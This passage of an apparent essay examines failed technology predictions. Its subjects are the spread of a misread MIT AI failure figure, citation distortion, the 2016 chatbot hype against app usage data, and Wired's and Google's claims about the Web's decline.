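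The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organizations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%. This sample wasn't random, and people who agree to an interview about AI may differ from those who decline.

Fortune's article described a larger sample than the report did, with 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments, and made a simpler claim. The article came out on August 18, and when technology shares fell the next day, commentators gave the MIT figure as one of the reasons. People have since quoted it as the failure rate of AI projects in general. Few of them mention that the report also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of the companies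 had bought a subscription.

### Citation distortion and the Woozle effect

Medical researchers misquote each other in similar ways, and their references make the process easier to follow. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, traces one example. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and some researchers believed it also forms in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Greenberg collected all the English-language papers on the subject in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and mapped how they cited one another.

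The map had 242 papers and 675 citations that addressed the belief, and 220,553 citation paths that supported it. A path is any route from one paper to another through their references. Paths multiply because a new review that cites ten earlier reviews adds every route that already ran through them, even if its author has done no experiment. Greenberg called this amplification.

Greenberg also found citation bias. Papers whose data supported the belief received 94% of the citations to original data, while those whose data weakened or refuted it received 6%. The remaining distortions were kinds of invention. Some papers cited a source for the opposite of what it had found, or for something it did not discuss, which Greenberg called a dead end citation. Others cited a hypothesis as fact, and after enough citations it was accepted as fact without any new evidence. Scientists' applications for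 government research grants contained the same distortions and used the belief to justify funding.

Most of this also happened with the voice search figure. YouGov's reference to a comScore report is a dead end citation, and Recode turned a conditional forecast into a plain statement. The lists of voice search statistics are examples of amplification, because their compilers counted no searches themselves. Citation bias is a weaker match, since few marketers had read contrary evidence that they could have ignored.

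Greenberg examined a single belief in a small field, so the paper shows how distortion can happen but not how common it is. In 2015, Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge estimated how often citations are inaccurate by pooling 28 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources they cited. About a quarter of the statements contained an error. When they repeated the analysis with more studies in 2025, the figure was about 17%. If each citation in a chain had an independent 17% chance of introducing an error, only 39% of claims would still be accurate after five citations. Marketing articles, which have no peer reviewers and often no references, probably contain more errors.

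Researchers on family violence had already named this problem the "Woozle effect," a term Beverly Houghton used in 1979 and Richard Gelles took up in 1980. It comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet walk around a clump of trees following what they think are the tracks of an animal called a Woozle. The tracks are their own, so there are more each time they go around. Gelles described how the effect starts. One researcher reports a finding with its qualifications, such as a small and unrepresentative sample. Another cites the finding without the qualifications. Others then cite both, and the finding looks as if two studies have established it.

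Pooh's mistake differs from an ordinary misquotation because his own tracks seem to be fresh evidence each time he circles back to them. The same thing happened when Murray credited comScore and Meeker together. For the same reason, counting the pages that repeat a figure doesn't verify it.

### How to trace a figure

The ITPro article that compared comScore with Gartner also includes the statistic that "Google voice search queries increased by 35x in 2016 compared to 2008."

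1. Write the sentence down and work out exactly what it claims. Here the measure is the number of voice queries on Google, which is a level and not a share, and the period is 2008 to 2016. ITPro gives no source, although the sentence before it cites Google.

2. Search for the number together with a distinctive word, and look only at pages older than the one you started from. "35", "voice" and "2008" lead to coverage of Meeker's slides in June 2016. Cisco's article has the number as growth of "over 35 times" in Google voice search queries. It names no method either, so the trail continues.

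3. Open the oldest document and find out how somebody produced the number. Search Engine Watch describes the slide: the source was Google Trends, a public tool that charts the popularity of search phrases, and the chart followed three phrases, "Navigate Home", "Call Mom" and "Call Dad". Nobody had counted voice queries. If the trail had stopped at a name with no document behind it, the next step would have been to write to that person or company, as Clark did.

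4. Check whether the method can support the claim. Google Trends shows how popular a phrase is relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, and does not give the number of queries. People can also type "call mom", and those who say it usually want to make a phone call and not to find anything out. The size of the increase is fragile as well. A phrase that rose 35-fold to reach 100 must have started below 3, and Google Trends rounds to whole numbers. Starting from 2, the rise to 100 would be 50-fold, and from 3 it would be 33-fold.

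5. Compare the copies. Search Engine Watch called the three phrases a "surprisingly accurate" way to track voice search, but it had no count of voice searches to compare them with. Cisco mentioned "Call Mom" and "Call Dad" but did not explain that the growth figure rested on such phrases, and ITPro left them out altogether. Neither adds any evidence to Meeker's slide.

6. Rewrite the claim so that it says no more than the original can support. In this case: between 2008 and 2016, three phrases that people often say to their phones became about 35 times as popular on Google Trends. That is reasonable evidence that more people were giving voice commands. It says nothing about how many searches were spoken in either year, and an advertiser could not use it to decide how much to spend on voice search.

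## Did chatbots replace apps?

In 2016, several large software companies predicted that people would message bots instead of opening a separate app for each task. That didn't happen. Five months after Facebook opened its messaging app to bots, the executive in charge of the app conceded that bots couldn't yet replace apps, and people went on to download more apps than before. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to software, though, so part of the prediction may only have been early.

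### The case for bots

In the March 2016 keynote, Nadella ranked conversation alongside the graphical interface, the Web and the touchscreen as a change in how people use computers. His main evidence was a story about the 80-year-old mother of Qi Lu, a Microsoft executive. She lived in China and had trouble navigating websites and finding the right apps, but on WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, she could talk to friends, businesses and bots in one place.

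The key line in the Nadella and Myerson transcript is "bots are like new applications". KSDK, a television station, quoted it as "Bots are the new apps", a stronger claim. Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) also used the stronger version.

One figure in the keynote, however, suggested that people had hardly begun to talk to their computers. Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, was answering a million spoken questions a day, while more than 270 million people were using Windows 10, which included it. That is about one spoken question per user every nine months, although some users lived in countries without Cortana and others typed their questions.

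Facebook had a better argument, because people already spent a lot of time in its messaging apps. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, announced in January that "Threads are the new apps". In *Here's to 2016 with Messenger* (2016), he reasoned that a message thread with a shop keeps the customer's identity and past orders in one place, so customers don't have to log in or download an app they will use only once. When Facebook let outside developers build bots in April, *Messenger Platform at F8* (Marcus, 2016) reported that Messenger had more than 900 million monthly users. According to O'Reilly's *Why 2016 is shaping up to be the Year of the Bot* (2016), Messenger and WhatsApp together carried 60 billion messages a day, three times as many as text messaging did at its peak.

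People were supposedly tired of apps. Forrester's *Bots* (2016) reported that consumers spent 84% of their time in five apps each month. Bot makers could read this as a sign that the other apps were failing, but the five popular ones were still apps, and a company whose app people ignore may find that they ignore its bot too. According to *Bots*, the best apps, such as Uber, already gave people what they wanted with almost no effort, which left a bot little to improve.

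Sam Lessin, an investor who was also building a conversational assistant called Fin, made the boldest forecast. In *On Bots, Conversational Apps and Fin* (Slow Ventures, January 2016), Lessin bet that the move to bots would be "far more disruptive and interesting" than the move from the Web to mobile apps. Lessin's reasons were mostly about developers. A bot runs on the developer's own servers, so there is one version to fix instead of several versions on millions of phones, and it can use far more data and computing power than a phone has. It can also treat each user differently, whereas an app is much the same for everyone who installs it.

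Lessin named no measure or date for his prediction, but he argued that apps had changed less than people thought because Facebook, Google and Amazon still dominated communication, search and commerce, as they had before apps. By that standard, bots would have had to unseat at least one of the three companies to be more disruptive than apps.

Chris Messina, who invented the hashtag and then worked at Uber, popularised the term "conversational commerce" for buying things through messages. Interviewed by Koetsier in *Will Messaging Bots Eat Mobile Apps?*, Messina argued that most apps are still designed for someone who sits down and concentrates on one task, as at a desktop computer, whereas people use phones in short bursts. Someone can ask a bot to move them to a later flight and do something else until it replies. This is a good argument for receiving updates by message, but a weaker one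 for tasks such as choosing shoes, where the customer wants to see many options at once.

### What Gartner meant by the post-app era

Gartner (2015) predicted that smart agents would "facilitate" 40% of mobile interactions by 2020. Whether that was far-fetched depends on what counts as facilitating, which could include software that decides which notification to show first.

The following September, Gartner (2016) explained the other half of that forecast, the coming "post-app era". "Apps are not going away," said David Willis, one of its analysts. Gartner said the post-app era meant more data and code in the cloud and less on the phone, and that it had already begun and would continue "through 2020 and beyond". This definition made the forecast much harder to get wrong, because the post-app era could arrive while people kept using every app they had.

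In December, Gartner (2016) forecast that assistants would handle 20% of all smartphone interactions by 2019. If the two forecasts measured the same thing, the share had to rise from 20% in 2019 to 40% in 2020. That requires a growth rate of 0.98, more than twice the rate needed for Ng's forecast about speech and images. Even over two years, the rate would be 0.49. Gartner either expected a sudden acceleration or had lowered its forecast without withdrawing the old one.

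Gartner's own survey gave little support to either figure. In the autumn of 2016, Gartner (2017) asked 3,021 people in the United States, Britain and China about their phones, and 35% said they used a virtual assistant, up from 31% a year earlier. In the United States and Britain, the most common use of the leading assistants was checking the weather. Use of shopping apps also rose four percentage points over the same year, from 56% to 60%.

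Jessica Ekholm, the Gartner research director who presented the survey, still saw in it "the beginning of the post-app era", because the share of people using six to ten apps a month had fallen by 6.2 points to 33%. Some of those people may have moved up to eleven or more, so the drop doesn't show that people were using fewer apps. Later in the same press release, she said the conversational interface "is not replacing apps".

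Gartner also forecast that a fifth of brands would abandon their apps by 2019, but nobody publishes the census of brands and their apps needed to check this.

### What became of the bots

Developers built bots quickly. Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016) reports that Messenger had more than 30,000 bots by September 2016, three times as many as in July. This count shows that bots were available, but not how many people used one more than once.

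Marcus told a conference the same month that bots had become "really overhyped very, very quickly" and that their basic quality wasn't good enough to replace traditional apps. Facebook had given developers only two weeks to build the first ones. Marcus thought these were normal early problems and said the bots were improving. He cited new ones that could take payments or show web pages inside Messenger, features that made them more like apps.

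In April, days after the launch, the trade magazine eWEEK had reported that most bots worked like recorded phone menus and failed if a user strayed from the expected words. Facebook's showcase shopping bot, Spring, asked what the customer wanted and then offered five suggestions, which made it a poor way to shop for shoes. Bots also wouldn't cure app fatigue, because with 50,000 to choose from, people would have to remember which ones existed and what to say to each, without even an icon on the screen to remind them.

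A year after Messenger bots launched, The Ringer's *The Chatbot Revolution Is on Hold* (2017) found that many of them were clumsy copies of mobile web pages. Google had also released Allo, a messaging app with a built-in assistant. By April 2017, Allo was not among the 400 most downloaded apps on either iPhones or Android phones.

Facebook's most ambitious effort was M, an assistant inside Messenger that could book restaurants and buy plane tickets. People supervised the software and stepped in when it failed, so M avoided the worst failures of ordinary bots. But Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant* reported that M was only available to about 2,000 people in California. Facebook closed it on January 19, 2018. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* quoted the company as saying it had started the project to learn what people wanted from an assistant,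 and had learned a lot. Since Facebook never offered M widely, its closing doesn't show that the public rejected it. Facebook probably closed M because a service that relied on staff was too expensive to offer to 900 million people.

Messina admitted to having been wrong about conversational commerce in the headline of a June 2018 essay. According to Opus Research (2018), a firm that studies conversational technology, Messina still claimed to have "nailed it" about companies moving from mass emails to one-to-one messages. The mistake concerned automation, because nobody had worked out how to run automated conversations that were both ethical and good for sales. Opus Research agreed that thousands of brands had put some kind of assistant on a messaging service, mostly so that customers could help themselves. Companies were using bots for customer service, where they competed with call centres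 more than with apps.

### A forecaster who marked his own work

Lessin publicly reviewed the January forecast twice before the end of the year, which few of the forecasters in the table did. The first review, Slow Ventures' *Bots in 2016* (2016), appeared mid-year and listed three things that Lessin had underestimated. Building a good conversation was "insanely hard" with the tools available. Most bots were worse versions of existing apps; ordering a car by message, for example, was slower than using an app. And users didn't know whether to expect the range of a person or the accuracy of a machine, and judged bots harshly on both.

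Lessin also listed three things the January essay had got right: the lack of a business model, the strong incentives for big companies to push bots, and the difficulty of getting users to come back. Two of these were warnings, which had come true because bots were doing badly. Neither list included the essay's central claim that bots would be more disruptive than apps. Lessin remained "very bullish" and now predicted that the next year for bots would be like 2001 to 2007 for the Web.

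About six months after that forecast, in December, Slow Ventures' *Bot Check-In* (2016), subtitled "A Year of Disappointment", said that a major shift in 2017 was doubtful. Lessin now had a better explanation for the failure. The language tools were "90% solutions", good enough for a demonstration but far short of what a service needs, and Lessin guessed that each further nine of accuracy (99%, 99.9% and so on) would take ten times as much data and effort. As a rough calculation, if ordering a pizza takes five exchanges and the bot understands each one 90% of the time, it completes the order without a mistake only 59% of the time, compared with 95% if it understands each one 99% of the time.

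These reviews are more candid than anything Gartner published about the post-app era, and they show how a forecaster can learn from a failed prediction. But Lessin could still concede that the year had been disappointing and keep believing, without giving a date, that people would one day talk naturally to bots.

### Grover's argument about WeChat

The forecasters' favourite precedent was WeChat, which people in China already used to pay bills, book flights and order food. Dan Grover, who worked on WeChat, thought American forecasters had misunderstood it. In his April 2016 essay *Conversational UIs*, he accepted that WeChat had taken over many jobs that apps do elsewhere, but denied that conversation was the reason.

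WeChat's Official Accounts, which let businesses appear in a user's list of chats, worked by message when they launched in 2012. On the Guangzhou metro's account, users chose from a list of services by typing a number, as in a telephone menu. Typing words in Chinese would have been even more trouble. People liked the accounts anyway, because the alternative was to download a large app over a slow connection or wait on hold.

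WeChat then added conversational features to the accounts, such as speech recognition and software that could pick out names and requests from a message. It also added non-conversational features: a fixed menu with three tabs, web pages that identified the user automatically, payments, and QR codes that customers could scan at restaurant tables. The non-conversational features were far more successful. Grover treated this period as a great experiment in conversational interfaces because the same businesses could offer both kinds of features to the same users.

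Grover concluded that WeChat had removed the irritating parts of using an app: installing it, logging in, paying and managing its notifications. None of these improvements requires a conversation, and a business could get the same benefits by showing an ordinary page of buttons inside WeChat.

Microsoft's website for bot developers showed a sample conversation in which a customer ordered a pizza by message, and Grover counted more than 73 taps to type the customer's side of it. Grover then ordered a real pizza from Pizza Hut's account inside WeChat in 16 taps. Six of these were for a payment PIN and one was to dismiss tips for new users, which leaves nine for choosing the pizza and placing the order. The page also showed the number of slices, the toppings, the delivery address and the price together, whereas a bot has to go through such details one at a time.

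The ratio of 73 to 16 taps comes from a single order, using a bot from Microsoft's own advertisement, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Taps are also an imperfect measure of effort, since people type familiar words quickly. A customer could speak the order instead, but Grover argued that speech is better only when it is faster than tapping, as with setting a timer, and that ordering a pizza involves too many choices.

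Chat does better when the software has already stored the customer's usual order. Typing and sending "the usual" takes ten taps, and the six-digit PIN brings the total to 16, the same number Grover needed with the menu. Without the PIN, the message would be quicker than the menu Grover used, though a menu with a "repeat last order" button would be quicker still. Grover's argument is therefore strongest against bots that have no information about their users, which was true of nearly all bots in 2016.

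AVC's *Checking In On Chat Bots* reported that Ted Livingston, chief executive of the messaging app Kik, had concluded that users weren't looking for conversation and that WeChat had succeeded by making services easy to access. Kik's developers had built more than 20,000 bots by then, so his conclusion went against the company's earlier hopes. In January 2017 WeChat launched Mini Programs, small apps with ordinary buttons that open inside WeChat without installation.

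### What people downloaded and paid for

App Annie, an app analytics company, estimated that installs of new apps rose. They would probably have fallen if bots had replaced apps by 2020. Its *State of Mobile* reports cover Apple's and Google's stores and the independent Android stores in China. Apple and Google don't publish complete counts, so App Annie estimated them from the stores' public rankings and the sales records of developers who used its software. Its spending figures include what users paid through the stores, including the stores' commission, but not advertising or physical goods.

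App Annie later became data.ai and then part of a competitor, Sensor Tower. The table uses data from a second firm, Appfigures, for the most recent years. Appfigures covers only Apple's and Google's stores, so its totals are lower, and the two series can't be joined.

| Year | Estimate by | Downloads | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | App Annie | about 144 billion | about $58 billion |
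| 2018 | App Annie | 194 billion | $101 billion |
| 2020 | App Annie | 218 billion | $143 billion |
| 2023 | data.ai | 257 billion | $171 billion |
| 2024 | Appfigures | about 110 billion | $127 billion |
| 2025 | Appfigures | about 107 billion | $156 billion |

The 2016 figures come from App Annie's statement that downloads grew by 35% and spending by 75% between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the year in Gartner's forecast, downloads were about 50% higher than in 2016 and spending had more than doubled.

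The more recent figures are mixed. By Appfigures' count, downloads peaked at about 135 billion in 2020 and had fallen by a fifth by 2025, while spending kept rising. The fall in downloads is weak evidence that chatbots were replacing apps, because it began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and followed a year in which people stuck at home had installed many apps. Downloads also count only new installations, so a person who uses the same twenty apps every day for a year adds nothing to the total.

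Spending is also a poor test because app stores don't process payments for food, taxis or hotel rooms. A bot could take every pizza order without reducing the spending in the table. The figures rule out a general collapse of apps after 2016, but they can't show whether chat has taken over particular tasks.

### The second attempt

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could understand almost anything a user typed, which fixed the most obvious fault of the 2016 bots. The sceptic at eWEEK had called the bot hype "five years too early", but even that estimate, which pointed to 2021, was more than a year too soon.

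OpenAI soon tried to build the kind of platform that Facebook had wanted. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services from companies such as Expedia and Instacart. The model decided when to use a plugin, so users no longer had to remember special commands. Few people used plugins. Raza Habib, chief executive of the software company Humanloop, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wrote that Altman believed many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024.

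By then OpenAI had opened the GPT Store, a directory of customised versions of ChatGPT. At the opening in January 2024, it announced that users had already made three million of them. Like the figure of 30,000 for Messenger bots, this was a count of what people had built, not of how much it was used.

In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps inside ChatGPT from companies including Spotify, Zillow and Booking.com. These put maps, playlists and buttons into the conversation, so a person looking for a house could ask for three bedrooms in Pittsburgh and then drag a map around. The design is similar to what Grover described. The user starts with a sentence, which is a quick way to make a complicated request, and then gets a screen that makes it quick to compare the results.

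Payment proved harder to build into chatbots. OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, beginning with American sellers on Etsy. In March 2026 it decided to let merchants use their own checkouts and to focus on helping people find products. By 2016, WeChat users already paid for nearly everything with the app, an advantage no American chat service has matched.

The agents of late 2026 don't need shops to build anything or users to find the right bot. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has a rival agent named Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October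 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is roughly 5,000 times as many people as ever had access to M.

### Which part of the 2016 claim holds now?

The prediction that people would want to talk to software has come true. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, nearly as many as Messenger had each month when Marcus opened it to bots. Agents that act through a user's accounts also make Nadella's description of assistants as "meta apps" look more reasonable than it did when Cortana was answering a million questions a day.

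The claim that people would have nothing to install has held up less well. ChatGPT was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025, according to Apple, and Appfigures estimated that users had spent about $3 billion through its mobile app by the end of that year. Chatbots have become one of the most successful kinds of app, and their subscriptions now add to the spending figures that people cite as proof that the app market is healthy.

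The claim that bots would displace apps remains unproven. Zuckerberg's 10 million accounts are fairly early evidence of adoption, since they amount to less than 3% of the two countries' population and include any that people opened and never used again. Gartner has since forecast a fall in app use by 2027, but that date hasn't arrived.

To show displacement, a researcher would have to study a specific task, such as food delivery. If people place fewer orders in delivery apps after they start using an agent, the agent may be replacing those apps. But early users probably differ from everyone else, and they may have been changing their habits anyway. A company could address this by giving the agent to a random half of its waiting list and comparing the two groups after six months.

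The comparison would have to measure what people do themselves, because an agent that orders dinner by opening a delivery app on the user's phone may register as app use even if the user never looks at the screen. It would also have to include total orders, because an agent that makes ordering easier might lead people to order more often. If the group with the agent orders 12 meals a month, eight through the agent and four by hand, while the group without it orders ten by hand, the agent has replaced six orders and added two. A company that counted all eight agent orders as replacements would overstate displacement by a third.

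## Did the web page disappear?

In 2010, Wired promoted apps as successors to the Web, six years before Microsoft and Facebook promoted bots as successors to apps. The Web is the part of the internet that people use by opening linked pages in a browser. Email, video calls and most phone apps use the internet without the Web. Writers announced the Web's end in 1997, in 2010 and again in 2025, when they cited AI as the cause. There are far more web pages now than in 1997 or 2010, but people spend most of their phone time in apps, so the 2010 announcement was partly right.

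### Push media

With push media, people choose subjects once and the software keeps sending material, whereas on the Web they request each page by clicking a link or typing an address. A 1997 feature in the American Journalism Review called email the ultimate push and Web surfing the ultimate pull. PointCast, the best-known push program, mixed advertisements with headlines that users could click to read more.

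Kelly and Wolf argued that people felt lost among so many web pages. They cited a survey in which half of regular users said they no longer surfed and went to the same sites each time. But those people may have found the sites they wanted, and they still needed a browser to reach them. Kelly and Wolf also expected advertisers, who thought banner ads were too small, to spend heavily on push. Searls, in *Marketsmith*, objected that Wired wanted to replace the Web with media better suited to advertising.

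Like Wired, Jesse Berst of the technology site ZDNet declared the browser dead. He wrote on March 14, 1997 that "the browser died on Wednesday", and attributed its death to two newly proposed standards for sending channels of information over the internet. Quinn (1997) copied the column to a mailing list the same day, in *Re: Push-Technology and Technology News*.

In 1997 PointCast turned down a reported $450 million offer from News Corporation. In 1998 it abandoned a plan to sell shares to the public, and in 1999 a small company called Launchpad Technologies bought it for about $7 million. The service closed in 2000. Kelly and Wolf had expected push to spread first in offices, which had the fastest connections, but PointCast downloaded so much that it slowed office networks, and many companies banned it.

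The Yankee Group's revenue forecast for push, which comes to about $6 billion a year by 2000, was far too high. All internet advertising in the United States brought in only about $8 billion that year, and the leading push company had just sold for $7 million.

One of the article's other forecasts came true. Kelly and Wolf expected the number of web pages to grow from 150 million to a billion by 2000. In January 2000, the search company Inktomi announced that it had found more than a billion. This growth isn't evidence for or against their main claim, because they predicted that pages would multiply even as people turned to other media.

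Push later succeeded in other forms. Within a year, according to *The former next great thing*, Wired reported that email newsletters were a popular kind of push. By 2004, Wolf had called "Push!" the worst story Wired ever published, but that year he wrote that readers saw its predictions coming true in RSS, a format that lets people subscribe to updates from websites. *Receipts*, Zeldman's list of articles announcing the Web's death, quotes Wolf's 2004 article and points out that RSS made the Web more useful.

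Phone notifications are the most successful form of push. In Nieman Lab's *The web dies, the hype lives* (2010), a former journalist at the Wall Street Journal's website recalled that the site had once appointed a full-time push editor, with "tedious and horrible" results. The writer thought early push had failed because it could only reach people at a computer, a problem that phones solved. But a notification about a news story often opens a web page, so push did not replace the web page, contrary to Wired's prediction.

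In 2008, around its fifteenth anniversary, Wired published a list of five things it had wrongly declared dead or dying: commercial Web publishing, Web browsers, online song swapping, futurism and brands. The Long Now Foundation reproduced the list. Such admissions are unusual, but a list of failures doesn't show how many of the magazine's predictions came true. In 2010, Wired put "The Web Is Dead" on its cover.

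### What Anderson predicted in 2010

Chris Anderson, then Wired's editor-in-chief, made a narrower argument than the cover suggested. Newser's *The Web Is Dead. The Internet Rules* summarises the typical day he described, in which somebody checks email and Facebook on an iPad, listens to podcasts and talks on Skype. "You've spent the day on the Internet—but not on the Web," Anderson concluded. People chose these services because they worked better or suited their lives better. Phones' small screens also favoured single-purpose software, according to the extract in The Daily Beast's *Wired*.

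Anderson explained the limits of the argument in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Death of the Web*. He expected commercial content to move to closed platforms, such as apps, where companies had more control and could charge more easily. Amateurs and communities would stay on the Web, which was still best for them. He said the belief that all content and commerce had to go through a browser was ending.

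This is a reasonable claim about displacement, but it has no date or measure, and "dead" is a poor word for it. Anderson also admitted to "an element of wishful thinking", because publishers such as Wired's owner, Condé Nast, were betting on apps. Anderson's evidence was the success of the iPad, which showed that people wanted the device but not that they would stop using its browser. The Nieman Lab writer used an iPad to read Facebook, Twitter and the New York Times, all in a browser.

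### Half of the traffic, then a quarter

Most of the argument over the article was about its chart of how internet traffic was divided among different uses from 1990 to 2010. The Web's share fell from about half around 2000 to 23% in 2010, while video's grew to nearly half. A commenter on FlowingData's *Stacked area shows the Web is dead* pointed out that email had shrunk from about 4% to almost nothing on the same chart, which by the article's reasoning would mean that nobody used email any more.

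Rob Beschizza replied on the day the article appeared, in Boing Boing's *Wired uses this graph to illustrate Chris Anderson and Michael Wolff's claim* (2010). He redrew the chart to account for growth in total traffic. According to the network equipment maker Cisco, traffic rose from about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) in 2005 to 7 exabytes in 2010.

The redrawn chart was rough, as Beschizza acknowledged. He put total internet traffic in 2005 and web traffic in 2006 at about the same level, 1 exabyte, which leaves little room for other traffic. But precise figures aren't needed to conclude that web traffic grew. If the Web's share fell from 50% to 23%, its traffic could have shrunk only if total traffic grew less than 2.2-fold over the decade. By Beschizza's figures, total traffic grew sevenfold in the last five years alone. CodeClimber's *Is the web really dead* (2010) did the calculation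 with a total of half an exabyte in 2000. On those figures, web traffic rose from 0.25 exabytes to 1.6, more than sixfold.

Video makes such shares even harder to interpret because it uses far more bytes per hour than text. Suppose a household reads web pages for 30 hours a month and opens a half-megabyte page every minute, using 0.9 gigabytes. If email, music and everything else use another 0.9 gigabytes, the Web accounts for half of the household's traffic.

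A few years later the household reads web pages for 90 hours a month and also streams 10 hours of video at 0.72 gigabytes an hour. Web pages now use 2.7 gigabytes, video uses 7.2 and everything else still uses 0.9, for a total of 10.8. The Web's share of traffic has halved to 25%, although web traffic has tripled and the household spends nine times as long on web pages as on video.

*The Web is Dead* (2010), a blog post named after the article, compared the chart's figure for video with one from the audience measurement firm Nielsen. The chart measured bytes, while Nielsen measured time, and it put video at 3.9% of Americans' time online in July 2010. Techdirt's *Reports Of The Web's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated Through Lies, Damn Lies* (2010) added that people watched much of this video on YouTube, which is a website. The chart may therefore have counted some use of the Web as evidence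 of its decline.

Growth in bytes is not good evidence that the Web was healthy, either. According to the HTTP Archive, which measures popular web pages, a typical page grew from about 0.5 MB in 2010 to more than 2.5 MB in 2025. Web traffic could therefore have grown fivefold with no increase in page views.

### Time, sites and money since 2010

Anderson's claim was about how people spent their day, so time is a better test than traffic. He was right about phones. Flurry, which measured app use through its software, estimated that Americans spent 31 minutes a day in browsers on their phones and tablets in 2013, and 22 minutes in 2014. Over the same year, time in apps rose from 127 minutes a day to 139. The browser's share of the total fell from 20% to 14%. The minutes spent in browsers also fell, whereas the amount of Web traffic had not fallen in 2010.

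These estimates probably understate the time people spent on web pages. Facebook's app, for example, opens links in its own browser, so time spent reading a newspaper's website there may count as app use. Kelly and Wolf had expected browsers to disappear inside other programs in this way, and on this point they were closer to the truth than their magazine's cover.

comScore, the measurement firm that marketers wrongly credited with the voice search forecast, compared the thousand largest apps with the thousand largest mobile websites in 2016. The average website had 11.4 million American visitors a month, who stayed for 9.3 minutes each. The average app had only 4 million users, but each spent 188.6 minutes in it. Multiplying users by minutes gives apps about 88% of the time and websites about 74% of the visitors. A shop that wants to reach new customers will care more about visitors, whereas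 a company selling advertising by the hour will care more about time.

On computers, people moved in the opposite direction and began to write documents, read email and hold video calls in browsers instead of separate programs. Phones also brought people to the Web, and some of the time they spent in apps was time they had not previously spent online.

The Web did not die after Wired's article. Netcraft, a British company that surveys web servers, counted about 213 million sites in August 2010 and more than a billion in 2025. But most of the sites in the 2025 count are empty addresses or pages that a registration company generated automatically. Netcraft classes roughly 200 million as active, not many more than in 2012.

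Anderson's predictions about the media business were partly right. Film, music and social networking moved largely to apps, where many people pay for them, but magazines did not. Wired's first iPad issue sold about 100,000 copies in mid-2010, and sales had fallen to about 23,000 an issue by November. News Corporation launched an iPad newspaper called The Daily in 2011 and closed it the next year. Most newspapers and magazines still publish on websites, and many now charge for access there.

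Anderson also warned that "as goes the Web, so goes Google", because Google could not search what people did in apps. Google's revenue was about $29 billion in 2010, and its parent company's was about $350 billion in 2024. Google avoided the problem partly by moving into apps itself, with its Android phone software and YouTube. Anderson had recognised this as a possible escape.

### Google's sentence about the open web

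In April 2025 a federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in the software that websites use to sell advertising. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange, AdX, and DFP, the system publishers use to manage their advertisements. Google's lawyers opposed the sale in a memorandum on September 5. They wrote that "today, the open web is already in rapid decline" and that the sale would accelerate the decline and harm publishers that relied on "open-web display advertising revenue" (Search Engine Roundtable, *New Google Court Doc*, 2025).

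The open web usually means websites that anyone can visit without logging in, and display advertising means the banner and picture ads on those sites. Google's statement that the open web was in "rapid decline" was embarrassing because its executives had been telling the public the opposite. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Google got caught saying the open web is in 'rapid decline'*, recalled that Nick Fox, the executive in charge of search, had said in May that "from our point of view, the web is thriving".

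Google soon gave a different account of what its lawyers had meant. Dan Taylor, its vice president for global ads, wrote on X that the preceding sentence made clear they were discussing display advertising on the open web. On September 9 the company told the court that it had used "the shorthand phrase 'open web'" for this advertising "in a handful of instances", and filed a corrected version. Business Insider's *Google really doesn't want you to think the open web is in decline* reported the notice and the company's explanation. Business Insider had sued Google that week over its advertising business.

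The explanation is plausible. The case was about advertising, and "open-web display advertising" fits naturally in place of "the open web" because the harm the sentence describes is a loss of advertising revenue. But Pixel Envy's *Google Says the Open Web Is 'in Rapid Decline'* pointed out that Google's lawyers used the two terms separately elsewhere in the memorandum, and ended a long section on the subject with the words "accelerating the decline of the open web". The lawyers probably meant advertising in the disputed sentence, but they wrote as if a decline in one implied a decline in the other.

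A decline in display advertising could cause some web pages to disappear. Many websites depend on it, as The Decoder's *Google reframes its statements about the "rapid decline" of the open web* (2025) noted, and a site that can't pay its writers may close. But a site can replace lost advertising revenue with subscriptions, and many sites carry no advertising at all.

Like Wired's chart, the main figure in the memorandum measures only share. PPC Land's *Google warns open web advertising faces rapid decline amid breakup demands* reports that open-web display made up more than 40% of the display advertisements that Google's AdWords customers bought in January 2019, counted by the number of times an advertisement appeared, and 11% in January 2025. If the total had grown 3.6-fold in those six years, or about 24% a year, the number on the open web would have stayed about the same. Google needed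 to give the totals as well to show that the number had fallen.

Google's lawyers were more careful in a later brief, which referred in November to "the decline of open-web display advertising" and the rise of advertising in streaming, shops and apps (Google, 2025). This resembles Anderson's claim that commercial media would move away from the Web. Google also had a strong reason to make this argument, since a judge might hesitate to break up an already shrinking business.

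The memorandum also predicted that a forced sale would make things worse for publishers. Nobody can now check that prediction, because on September 2, 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to change how its digital ads business works but did not break it up (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Montoya (2026) argued in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the ruling would change very little for Google's monopolies.

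### Is AI ending the Web?

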